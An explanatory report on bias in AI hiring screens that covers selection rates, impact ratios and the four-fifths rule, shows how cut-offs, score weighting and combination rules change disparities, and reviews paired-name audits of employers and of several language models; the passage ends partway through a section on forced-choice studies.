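# Bias in AI-assisted hiring screens: how the question asked and the rule for combining scores change who is selected

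## How an AI hiring screen works and how unequal outcomes are measured

An AI hiring screen is software that gives each job applicant a score, a rank or a verdict, then passes some applicants on to a recruiter. Early versions were keyword filters inside applicant tracking systems, the databases where companies keep applications. Newer ones use a large language model (LLM), which can take a résumé as ordinary text and answer a question about it. A person usually still decides whom to hire, but only from the applicants the screen passes on.

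The worry about bias is that a screen may let through a smaller share of one group, such as women or Black applicants, than of another. Some of that gap can come from what the model learned in training, and some from what people ask it to judge, what kind of answer they want, and how they turn its answers into a shortlist. Two employers could therefore run the same model on the same applicants and interview different people.

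Nobody knows precisely how many employers use AI hiring screens. Probably the best recent figure comes from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, a report by SHRM, an association of human resources (HR) professionals, which found that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting. The share that screens applicants with AI is probably lower, because SHRM counts writing job postings and scheduling interviews as recruiting. The figure is also rough because SHRM surveyed its own panel without weighting the responses, and the report gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of the smallest organisations. Large employers receive more applications, so the share of applicants screened by AI could well be higher than the share of employers that screen with it.

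Companies that sell résumé services report much higher numbers. Resume Genius surveyed 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members and found 58% using AI to screen résumés. These polls also differ on how much the software does alone. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) summarised a poll in which 65% of hiring managers said that AI rejects applicants before any human review. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* covered another in which only 6% said that AI can advance or reject people with limited human review.

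### From résumé to shortlist

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, divide the process into five stages: parsing, representation, scoring, short-listing and the final decision. To see what happens at each stage, suppose a payroll clerk applies for a job as a payroll analyst.

Software first parses the applicant's résumé, extracting the text and sorting it into fields such as employers, dates and skills. Résumé layouts vary widely, which makes parsing harder. If the parser misreads a date, it will stay wrong at every later stage.

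The screen then compares her résumé with the job. The oldest method is to count keywords. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) gives the rule as a formula, in which an applicant advances if the résumé contains at least a threshold number of the required keywords. If the advertisement lists eight keywords and the threshold is five, her résumé must contain at least five of them. She gets no credit for "wage processing" if the advertisement uses "payroll administration".

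A later method addresses that problem by turning each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The screen computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. She advances if her similarity to the advertisement is above a threshold. Her "wage processing" now counts toward her score, but the score is harder to explain.

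In both of these methods, the formula always measures how closely a résumé resembles a job advertisement. With an LLM, somebody has to write a question, which involves several choices.

The *criterion* is what the model has to judge, such as how well an applicant's skills match the job, how well she would fit the company's culture, or how likely she is to be hired. The same applicant can score differently on each. For instance, to judge how likely she is to be hired, the model has to predict what employers will do, and employers may discriminate.

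The *answer format* is the form the answer must take, which may be a rating from 1 to 10, a yes or no, a choice between two applicants, or a ranking of the whole pool. In a *forced choice*, the model must pick one of two applicants and may not declare a tie, even if they don't differ in any relevant way. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that many working systems rule out ties because the employer needs a definite list of top candidates.

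The *wording* is how someone phrases the question once the criterion and the answer format are fixed. "Rate this applicant's skills from 1 to 10" and "From 1 to 10, how strong are this applicant's skills?" differ only in wording.

A *combination rule* then turns the model's answers into a single result. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes a system whose developers, K. Khelkhal and D. Lanasri, extracted years of experience with simple rules, compared skills by cosine similarity, and merged the results into a weighted overall score. Other rules take a vote among several answers or require the applicant to pass every question. The choice of rule can change whether an applicant goes forward. If the payroll clerk gets 8 for skills, 4 for experience and 9 for communication, her average is 7. She goes forward if the employer requires an average of at least 6.5,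 but not if it requires at least 5 on every question.

The last step is the *cut-off*, the score or rank above which applicants go forward. With a fixed score, an applicant's result depends only on her own answers. If the employer takes the top 20, it also depends on who else applied that week. The recruiter then picks from a list of those who passed, often with their scores attached, and may never see the applicants below the cut-off.

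An employer who buys a finished product may not have made these choices or even know what they were. Punzi and colleagues, who developed their analysis with staff at a bank, focus on recruitment software built on another company's general-purpose model. The firm that builds the software may lack technical information about the model, and the employer who uses the software knows even less. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against employment discrimination, told employers that in many cases they can still be liable for a vendor's tool. That advice appeared in the EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a guide to measuring the effects of hiring software.

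### Counting who gets through

The basic measure is the *selection rate*, the share of a group's applicants who go forward. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the screen advances 30 of the men and 21 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so for the women it is 21/30, or 0.70. With more than two groups, each group's rate is divided by the same highest rate. Groups can also be combinations, such as Asian women, because a comparison by race alone or sex alone might miss a disparity that affects them.

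Under the *four-fifths rule*, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC adopted in 1978. The women's ratio of 0.70 is below this threshold, but selecting 24 women instead of 21 would have raised it to 0.80. Under the Guidelines as codified (EEOC, 2024), a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the difference is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.8 may still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

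The table below shows why both exceptions matter. The last column gives the approximate probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the two groups had the same chance of selection.

| Applicants in each group | Selected | Impact ratio | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 and 21 | 0.70 | about 1 in 7 |
| 1,000 | 300 and 210 | 0.70 | less than 1 in 100,000 |
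| 10,000 | 3,000 and 2,700 | 0.90 | less than 1 in 100,000 |

The small pool fails the four-fifths rule, though chance could easily have produced its gap. The largest pool passes, even though chance is a very poor explanation for its gap and 300 more people from the disadvantaged group would have advanced if the rates had been equal. The EEOC called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" and warned employers that passing it might not be enough to show that a procedure was lawful.

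A screen's effect has to be measured at the screen itself, because later steps can offset it. A screen could have an impact ratio of 0.70 for women while later interviews favour the women who remain, so that men and women receive job offers at equal rates. Under the Guidelines, federal agencies look first at the result of the whole process, the "bottom line", and usually take no action over individual steps if that result shows no adverse impact.

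The legal standing of the rule is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. Former agency leaders replied that decades of Supreme Court decisions support the opposite view, according to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell. In October the EEOC's proposal to rescind the Guidelines went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Researchers can still use 0.8 as a reference point whatever happens to the rule, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on its legal status.

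Selection rates require a cut-off, and many experiments do not have one. For example, a researcher might ask a model to rate résumés from 1 to 100 without selecting any candidates. The usual measure is then the *standardised gap* (*d*), which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within groups. Dividing by the standard deviation allows comparisons between experiments that use different scales. If men average 60, women average 57.2, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10, then *d* is 0.28.

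This gap would be hard to notice on most individual résumés. But if the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a cut-off slightly above 65 passes about 30% of the men and 21% of the women, which again gives an impact ratio of 0.70. The same *d* can give quite different ratios, depending on where the employer sets the cut-off.

### Different treatment and different results

US employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral practice that selects groups at different rates. The EEOC gives the example of a physical agility test that everyone takes under the same conditions but that may screen out more women than men.

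A hiring practice that has a disparate impact can still be legal. The traditional analysis has three steps. First, the person challenging a particular practice shows that it has a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary to the business. If that defence succeeds, the third step is to determine whether another practice would work about as well and exclude fewer people. An impact ratio is relevant only to the first step.

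Disparate treatment in law usually means intentional discrimination, which is awkward to apply to a language model. A more practical test is whether changing only an applicant's protected trait would change the screen's result.

A screen can have disparate impact without disparate treatment, or the reverse. For example, a screen that rejects anyone with a gap of more than a year between jobs involves no disparate treatment, because it applies the same rule to everyone and doesn't use names or sex. But if a larger share of the women than of the men in the pool have taken such a gap to raise children, women will go forward at a lower rate, which is disparate impact.

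For the reverse case, suppose that the women in a pool of 100 men and 100 women have stronger résumés. On qualifications alone, 36 women and 30 men would pass the cut-off. But the model gives slightly lower scores to résumés with women's names, and six of those women fall below the cut-off as a result. The screen now passes 30 women and 30 men, so the impact ratio is 1.0 despite the bias.

### What a paired-application test can detect

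An impact ratio could not show what happened to those six women. The standard way to find such cases is the *paired-application test*, in which researchers submit applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name. Because the qualifications are the same, they cannot explain why one version does better. A model may give different answers to the same question, so researchers use many pairs and look for a consistent difference.

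Castleman and colleagues ran this kind of test on LLMs. They collected 186 job descriptions and had language models write a résumé that met each job's requirements. They then made a reworded copy of each résumé with the same qualifications and gave the two versions different signals of race and gender, covering Black and White men and women. The signals were either implicit, such as a name common in one group, or explicit, such as an award from a professional association for that group. They also randomised the order of the two résumés.

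When two applicants are equally qualified and the model may declare a tie, a tie is always the correct answer. When the model must choose one, no single pair has a correct answer, so the researchers check whether each group wins about half the time. They call the share of wins a selection rate, but it differs somewhat from the share of real applicants who go forward, because in these paired contests one side's gain is always the other's loss. If one group wins 55% of the pairs and the other 45%, dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.82. An employer cannot infer from this figure what the impact ratio would be in a real pool, where most applicants differ in their qualifications.

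The test also cannot detect a neutral criterion that puts a group at a disadvantage, because it measures only the response to the signal of group membership. In a paired test of the screen that rejects anyone with a year out of work, both versions of the résumé have the same employment history, so both pass or both fail regardless of the names. The test therefore finds no difference, however many women the screen rejects in practice.

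The same applies to whatever the job advertisement asks for. Castleman and colleagues treat the required and preferred qualifications in each description as relevant by definition, and hold them constant within each equally qualified pair. This is a sensible way to test whether a model responds to things it should ignore. It leaves open whether the employer should have asked for those qualifications, and how many people in each group have them. To find that out, someone has to look at the people who actually apply. Their selection rates would reflect the effect of the employment-gap rule, but the rates alone could not show whether a difference between groups came from the rule, the names or a real difference in qualifications.

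## The arithmetic of combining scores and setting a cut-off

Arithmetic with invented numbers can show how the cut-off and the combination rule change the effect of a gap in scores, whatever its cause, but not how large the gaps are in any real screen.

### One gap, many impact ratios

Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply to a company, and a model scores them all. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the men's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher (*d* = 0.2). The employer can be more or less selective by raising or lowering the cut-off score.

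| Share of the pool that goes forward | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,699 | 2,301 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 587 | 413 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 63 | 37 | 0.59 |

Every row uses the same model and applicants. The impact ratio falls because a bell curve thins out faster further from its centre, and a high cut-off is further from the women's centre than from the men's. At a score *x* standard deviations above the midpoint between the two averages, there are e^(−*dx*) women for every man. That is one woman per man at the midpoint, 0.77 at the cut-off for the top 10% and 0.63 at the cut-off for the top 1%. The impact ratios are lower than these figures because they count everyone above the cut-off, where women are even scarcer.

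A screen that rejects only the bottom 10% of the same pool has an impact ratio of 0.96. It rejects 587 women and 413 men, so a woman's risk of rejection is 42% higher than a man's. This difference is hard to see in the impact ratio because the ratio compares pass rates.

Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, do the same calculation for many sizes of gap. They fix the selection rate of the higher-scoring group instead of that of the whole pool, so their figures differ slightly. With a gap of 0.5, the impact ratio is 0.62 when half of the higher-scoring group goes forward and 0.38 when a tenth does. Even when three quarters go forward, the ratio is 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule.

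These are expected values, and the result in a single small pool can be far from them. Sackett and colleagues consider 300 applicants, 60 of them from a minority, competing for 30 places. Even with no gap, the impact ratio would fall below 0.8 in about 24% of such pools. With a gap of 0.5, it would still be at least 0.8 in about one pool in nine.

The bell curve is also an assumption, and language models' scores may not fit it. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, found that ten models' scores for invented résumés were lopsided, with many extreme values, and that the average gap was a poor guide to who got selected. Suppose, for example, that men and women have the same average score, so that *d* is zero, but the women's scores have a standard deviation 10% smaller. If the cut-off is two of the men's standard deviations above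 the average, 2.3% of the men and 1.3% of the women pass, which gives an impact ratio of 0.58.

### Averaging several questions

Suppose the model rates each applicant on five questions, covering areas such as skills, experience and communication. Men average 0.2 standard deviations higher than women on each one. Applicants who do well on one question tend to do somewhat better on the others, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two. The gap in the average of the five ratings is then 0.30 standard deviations of that average, larger than the gap on any single question.

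We can see why by putting every rating on a scale where the standard deviation within each group is 1. Men then lead by 5 × 0.2, or 1, on the sum of the five ratings. The variance of the sum is 1 for each of the five questions plus 0.3 for each of the 20 ordered pairs of questions, or 11 in total. The standard deviation is the square root of 11, or 3.32, so the gap is 1/3.32, or 0.30 standard deviations. If the ratings were perfectly correlated, the sum would have a standard deviation of 5 and the gap would stay at 0.2. The sums are less spread out than that because many applicants are strong on one question and weak on another, so their ratings partly cancel out.

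For *k* questions with equal gaps *d* and correlation *r*, the general formula is:

gap of the sum = *kd* / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*)

Dividing the sum by *k* to get an average shrinks the lead and the standard deviation equally, so the gap in standard deviations is the same as for the sum. If the top 10% of the pool goes forward, the impact ratio is 0.70 with a single question and 0.59 with the average of five.

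The gap grows more when the questions are less correlated. It would be 0.45 if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.3, it stays below 0.37 however many questions the employer adds, because the formula approaches *d*/√*r*.

Averaging can also shrink a gap. If one question has a gap of 0.5 and the other four have none, the lead on the sum is 0.5, and the gap in the average is 0.5/3.32, or 0.15. If the top 10% advance, the impact ratio would be 0.41 using only the question with the gap and 0.77 using the average of all five.

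Personnel psychologists Sackett and Ellingson published formulas for the gap of a combined score on job tests in 1997, long before anyone screened résumés with language models. Combining a test that has a gap of 1.0 with an unrelated test that has no gap gives a gap of 0.71. Sackett and colleagues explain that many fellow researchers assumed the result would be the average of the two gaps, 0.5. Adding a third, fourth and fifth such test with no gap lowers the combined gap to 0.58, 0.50 and 0.45, so each addition helps less than the one before.

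Adding a test with a smaller gap can increase the overall gap. For example, two equally weighted tests with gaps of 1.0 and 0.8 and a correlation of 0.3 have a combined gap of 1.12. At that correlation and weighting, a second test reduces the gap only if its own gap is less than about 61% of the first test's.

Gaps in real tests can be large enough for this to matter. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007), in *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact*, cite a 1996 study in which a verbal ability test had a gap of 1.03. Combining it with a structured interview, a test of judgement in work situations and a questionnaire about applicants' backgrounds reduced the gap to 0.63. Without the verbal test, the other three together had a gap of 0.23. A reduction like this may still not pass the four-fifths rule. *Adverse Impact and Predictive Efficiency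 of Various Predictor Combinations* (1997) found that adding tests with small gaps to one with a large gap substantially reduced the overall gap, but that most combinations still failed the rule.

### Averaging repeated runs

A language model may rate the same résumé 6 on one run and 8 on the next. An employer can reduce this randomness by asking the same question several times and averaging the answers. But if the model tends to rate women lower, that tendency is present on every run, so averaging doesn't remove it.

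The same formula applies to averaging repeated runs, with *k* as the number of runs and *r* as the correlation between two runs. Suppose *d* is 0.2 on a single run and *r* is 0.5, so that half of the variation within each group is random error. Averaging five runs raises *d* to 0.26, and with more runs it approaches 0.28. If the top 10% goes forward, the impact ratio falls from 0.70 with one run to 0.63 with five, and eventually to 0.61.

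Averaging doesn't change the difference in points between men and women, but it removes the random error that had given some people in both groups a place by chance. This is good for applicants in one way, because their results depend less on luck. It also improves the shortlist if the ratings are accurate. But if the gap is due to bias, the employer is now applying that bias more consistently.

Voting can have the same effect. Suppose two résumés differ only in the name, and one passes on 55% of runs and the other on 45%, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer takes the majority verdict of five independent runs, the résumés pass 59% and 41% of the time, and the ratio falls to 0.69.

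### How weights change the gap

Employers often want some questions to count more than others. The gap in a weighted score is the weighted sum of the separate gaps, divided by the standard deviation of the weighted scores within groups. The table uses the earlier case of one question with a gap of 0.5 and four with no gap, with a correlation of 0.3 between questions. The four questions with no gap each have a weight of 1.

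| Weight of the question with the gap | Gap of the weighted score | Impact ratio if the top 10% goes forward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| No other questions | 0.50 | 0.41 |

An employer can set unequal weights without meaning to. Suppose the model uses most of a 10-point scale when it rates skills, with a standard deviation of 2, but gives nearly everyone a 7 or 8 on each of the other four questions, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a plain average of the five ratings, the skills rating has four times the influence of any other, because the others hardly distinguish between applicants. If skills is the question with the gap, the fourth row of the table describes the employer's screen, though the employer believes the second row does. Converting each rating to standard deviations before averaging would fix this.

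### Trading predicted performance against adverse impact

The question with the largest gap may also be the best at predicting who will do the job well, so giving it less weight could make the employer's predictions less accurate. Personnel psychologists call the correlation between a test score and later job performance the test's *validity*, and some tests with high validity have large gaps.

De Corte and colleagues developed a method for finding the weights that give the highest impact ratio at each level of predicted performance. These weights are *Pareto-optimal*, which means that no other weights could improve one of the two outcomes without making the other worse.

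Their main example has four measures: a cognitive ability test, a structured interview, a test of conscientiousness and a questionnaire about the applicant's background. They took the validities, correlations and Black–White gaps from earlier research. The gap was 1.00 for the cognitive test and between 0.09 and 0.33 for the other three. A quarter of the applicants were Black, and the employer selected 15% of the pool.

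| Aim | Predicted performance of those selected (standard units) | Impact ratio | Weight of the cognitive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance | 0.78 | 0.30 | 28% |
| Give up about 5% of it | 0.74 | 0.48 | 9% |
| Reach an impact ratio of 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0% |
| Highest impact ratio | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0% |

Giving up 5% of predicted performance increases the selection of Black applicants by about half. Meeting the four-fifths rule requires giving up about 40% and leaves a score made up mostly of conscientiousness, with the interview as the only other part.

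Careless weighting can also lower predicted performance without improving the impact ratio. At an impact ratio of 0.48, the best weights give a predicted performance of 0.74 and the worst give 0.52. An employer who has never compared different weights could probably improve at least one of the two outcomes without worsening the other.

Sackett and colleagues stress that deciding which compromise to accept is a value judgement. They also argue that choosing weights this way doesn't conflict with the US Civil Rights Act of 1991. The act restricts treating scores differently by group, and these weights are the same for every applicant.

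The exact figures shouldn't be applied to a screen that uses a language model, because they assume that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in every group, and they rely on estimates from research on conventional tests. Weights that suit one set of applicants may also work less well on the next, a problem that *Diversity Shrinkage* examines by testing the method's weights on fresh data. Rottman et al. (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, point out that earlier methods typically dealt with only a few scores per applicant, while newer tools can extract many variables from a résumé. The most basic requirement is to know how well each question predicts job performance. An employer who has never compared the model's ratings with later performance can calculate how new weights would change the impact ratio, but not how much less accurately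 the screen would predict performance.

### Yes-or-no answers

Some screens ask for a yes or no on each question instead of a rating. Suppose a screen has five questions, and 90% of men and 81% of women pass each one. Each question then has an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above 0.8. The impact ratio of the whole screen depends on how many passes the employer requires.

If the answers are independent within each group, the chance of passing all five is the chance of passing one, raised to the fifth power. That is 59% for men and 35% for women, an impact ratio of 0.59. If three passes out of five are enough, 99% of men and 95% of women go forward, and the ratio is 0.96. If one pass is enough, nearly everyone goes forward and the ratio is 1.00.

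In practice, someone who fails one question is more likely to fail another. In the extreme case, anyone who fails one question fails all five, so asking five gives the same result as asking one, and all three rules give a ratio of 0.90. For a case in between, suppose half the applicants get the same answer to all five questions and the other half get independent answers, which gives a correlation of 0.5.

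| Passes required | Impact ratio, independent answers | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| At least three | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| At least one | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

So when scores are correlated, the strict rule does less harm and the lenient rules help less. Requiring applicants to pass every question is riskiest for an employer when the list of requirements is long and they are unrelated, even if the gap between groups on each one is small. A question that everyone must pass may also face a separate legal challenge.

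The rules in the table select very different numbers of people, so the table alone is not enough to conclude that a vote is fairer than a requirement to pass everything. With independent answers, requiring five passes selects 47% of a pool with equal numbers of men and women, while requiring one pass selects almost everyone. When nearly everyone passes, the impact ratio has to be close to 1.

To compare the rules like for like, suppose each yes or no depends on whether an underlying score, which follows a bell curve, reaches a pass mark. Pass rates of 90% and 81% then correspond to a gap of 0.40 standard deviations in those scores. The employer can move the pass marks until each rule selects 47% of the pool.

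| Passes required | Men and women who pass each question | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 90% and 81% | 0.59 |
| At least three | 56% and 40% | 0.52 |
| At least one | 16% and 8% | 0.60 |

The lenient rules no longer have an advantage, and the majority vote is now the worst of the three. Like an average, a vote draws on all five answers, so five small gaps add up. Most of the improvement in the earlier table came from letting more people through, so an employer who must cut the pool to a fixed size can't count on a lenient-sounding rule to reduce the disparity.

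### Whether a lenient rule admits weaker applicants

If a screen lets more people through, some of them may be unable to do the job. How serious this is depends on whether applicants' answers to the questions predict who can do it.

Suppose half of the applicants are capable. If the five questions are good, a capable applicant might have a 90% chance of passing each one, and anyone else a 30% chance. With independent answers, requiring all five passes produces a shortlist that is over 99% capable, but it rejects 41% of the capable applicants. Requiring three passes keeps 99% of the capable applicants, and 86% of the shortlist is capable. Requiring only one pass lets in most of the other applicants too, and the capable share drops to 55%. In this example, the objection to the most lenient rule is strong, but the majority rule is probably better than the strictest one if the employer has time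 to interview more people.

Now suppose the questions have no validity, and capable and incapable applicants both pass each one 90% of the time. Half of the shortlisted applicants are capable under every rule. A stricter rule shortens the list without improving it, so any gap it creates between groups brings no benefit.

Real screens are likely to mix useful questions with useless ones. If the employer requires a pass on every question, adding a useless question that 90% of men and 81% of women pass removes nearly twice as large a share of the women as of the men, without improving selection. This favors checking questions one at a time over making the whole rule more lenient, which would also weaken the useful ones.

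Schools face much the same choice when they select pupils for gifted programmes. In *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*, McBee, Peters and Waterman (2014) compared rules that require a pass on every measure, a pass on any measure or a high enough average. They examined how each rule affects the number of pupils selected, the spread of their abilities and the accuracy of the selection, and noted that very little earlier research had compared such rules. *How You Identify Determines Who You Identify* (2026) used data on 40,834 pupils to model how different selection systems affect the size, diversity and academic profile of the group selected. Neither study is about hiring, but both treat the combination rule as something to test.

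### Fair parts, unfair whole

So far, every disparity has started with a gap on at least one question or with a difference in spread. A combination rule can create a disparity even when both groups pass every question at the same rate.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, give an example with two groups. Half of group A is highly qualified and always passes a test, and the other half has a 50% chance of passing. Everyone in group B has medium qualifications and a 75% chance of passing, so both groups have a 75% pass rate on a single test. If applicants take the test twice and need only one pass, 87.5% of group A and 93.75% of group B succeed. If they need both passes, group A does better, with a success rate of 62.5% compared with 56.25% for group B.

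This happens because passes are concentrated in the same people in group A but spread evenly in group B. A longer list of requirements makes the disparity severe. If applicants had to pass five such tests, 52% of group A and 24% of group B would go forward, for an impact ratio of 0.46. Yet an employer who checked each test separately would find equal selection rates.

Dwork and Ilvento focus mainly on *individual fairness*, which requires that the difference between two people's chances be no larger than the difference in their qualifications, measured on a scale suited to the task. Their motivating example is college admissions, but the arithmetic is the same for jobs. Suppose two employers each accept one applicant with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01, and that this difference of 0.49 is the largest their qualifications justify. The chance of at least one offer is 0.75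 for the first applicant and about 0.02 for the second. The difference is now 0.73, although each employer was fair. It would shrink again after many applications, as both chances approached 1, but few people can apply for that many jobs.

The order in which an employer reads applications can also affect who is selected. If it stops after finding 20 people who pass, early applicants have an advantage, and Dwork and Ilvento point out that people with friends at a company tend to hear about openings first. An employer that has all the applications can remove this advantage by shuffling them first.

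Unequal chances can arise even before anyone applies. In another of their examples, a job advertiser competes for website space with sellers of household goods, who bid heavily to reach new mothers. The job advertiser notices that too few women are seeing its advertisement, so it raises its bids for all women. More women now see it, but the sellers still outbid it for new mothers. The advertisement can then reach men and women equally overall while new mothers still don't see it. Comparing selection rates among applicants would not reveal this gap.

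### Several stages in a row

A disparity can also build up from one stage of hiring to the next. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) studied a process in which an employer chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire. They compared qualified people's chances of being selected in each group. Under certain conditions, the ratios between the groups' chances at each stage multiply, so three stages with a ratio of 0.90 each would give 0.73 overall.

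The main condition is that the screen must be fair to people who are qualified for the job, not only to those with good résumés. Bower and colleagues give the example of a skilled person whose résumé is poor because nobody taught them to write one. If this is more common in one group, the process as a whole will put that group at a disadvantage, even if the screen treats equally good résumés equally and the interviewers treat equally skilled candidates equally. According to a review in *From Models to Systems* (2024), *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020) applies the individual standard to such processes and comes to similar conclusions.

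The order of the stages can also change the result. Sackett and colleagues used four measures like those in the weighting example, with somewhat different gaps, and had the employer keep half the applicants at each of two stages. When the interview and conscientiousness test came first, followed by the two measures with large gaps, the final impact ratio was 0.39. In the reverse order it was 0.45, with almost the same predicted performance. Many people would expect a lower ratio when the measures with the largest gaps come first. Sackett and colleagues warn against treating this result as a general rule, because it depends on the measures and the applicants.

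Later interviews can offset a disparity from the screen only up to a point, because interviewers can choose only from the people who passed it. Bower and colleagues note that if the screen passes just one or two members of a small group, the outcome would still be unfair even if the employer hired every one of them.

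## Which groups models favour when the question is held fixed

The calculations above used assumed gaps between groups. To measure real gaps, researchers ask many models the same question in paired-application tests and similar experiments. The paired test comes from research on human employers, which also provides a benchmark.

### What human employers do

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers who advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Half had names common among White Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and the rest had names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a ratio of 0.67. A White name raised the callback rate by about as much as eight extra years of experience.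 A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names.

Two decades later the gap was smaller. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies, which contacted 24% of the applicants. Black names reduced the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, to about 0.92 times the rate for white names. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women were contacted equally often on average, because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

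### One yes-or-no question for 14 models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated this experiment with language models in place of employers. They wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, making 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in a pair differed only in the name. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager, consider one profile at a time and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

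Only the pairs with different answers affect the gap. If both applicants get a yes, the count of successful applicants rises by one for each group, and if both get a no, neither count changes. The gap is therefore:

gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

The gap is (*b* − *c*) / *n*, where *b* is the number of pairs in which only the White name passes, *c* is the number in which only the Black name passes, and *n* is the total number of pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

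If neither group had an advantage, each of these 1,396 pairs would be like a coin toss, and a split more uneven than about 735 to 661 would occur only one time in 20. The actual split was 953 to 443, far outside that range, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

| Model | Release | Share of "yes" answers | Only White name passes | Only Black name passes | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
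| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | 2.12 for White names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | 0.61 for Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 for Black names |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.16, not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | 0.14, not significant |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | 1.60 for Black names |

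GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four had no clear gap. Two of those nine gaps were small enough that they could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested.

The gap for GPT-3.5-turbo almost equals the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among employers, but the two are not directly comparable because the model passed 91% of applicants. The impact ratio for Black names is about 0.98. However, the model rejected about 10% of applicants with Black names and 8% of those with White names, so the risk of rejection was roughly a quarter higher for applicants with Black names.

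The results for gender are similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models favoured women. The largest gap was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku. Since that model passed only 25% of applicants, the impact ratio for men was about 0.79, the only one in the study below four-fifths. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also found an advantage for women in all five models it tested on Japanese résumés.

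Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in training caused it. The evidence for a reversal is thin, because only one of the models dates from before 2024. The paper also doesn't explain why GPT-oss-120b passed 13% of the profiles in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt and advertisements.

A model with no average gap may still respond to names. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs (12%), but the differences went in both directions about equally often. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs, which can persist even at the setting meant to prevent it. Testing pairs with identical names would have shown how many. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring models in India, likewise warns that the absence of a significant difference doesn't make a model neutral.

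### Stated traits and a forced choice

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) used a different design, in which a model had to choose between two applicants with different qualifications. Each résumé stated the applicant's gender and race, and whether the applicant reported a disability. The study covered 29 models and 177 occupations, with 400 pairs for each occupation. Because the researchers had set every qualification as a number, they could estimate how much each qualification and each trait changed the odds of being chosen.

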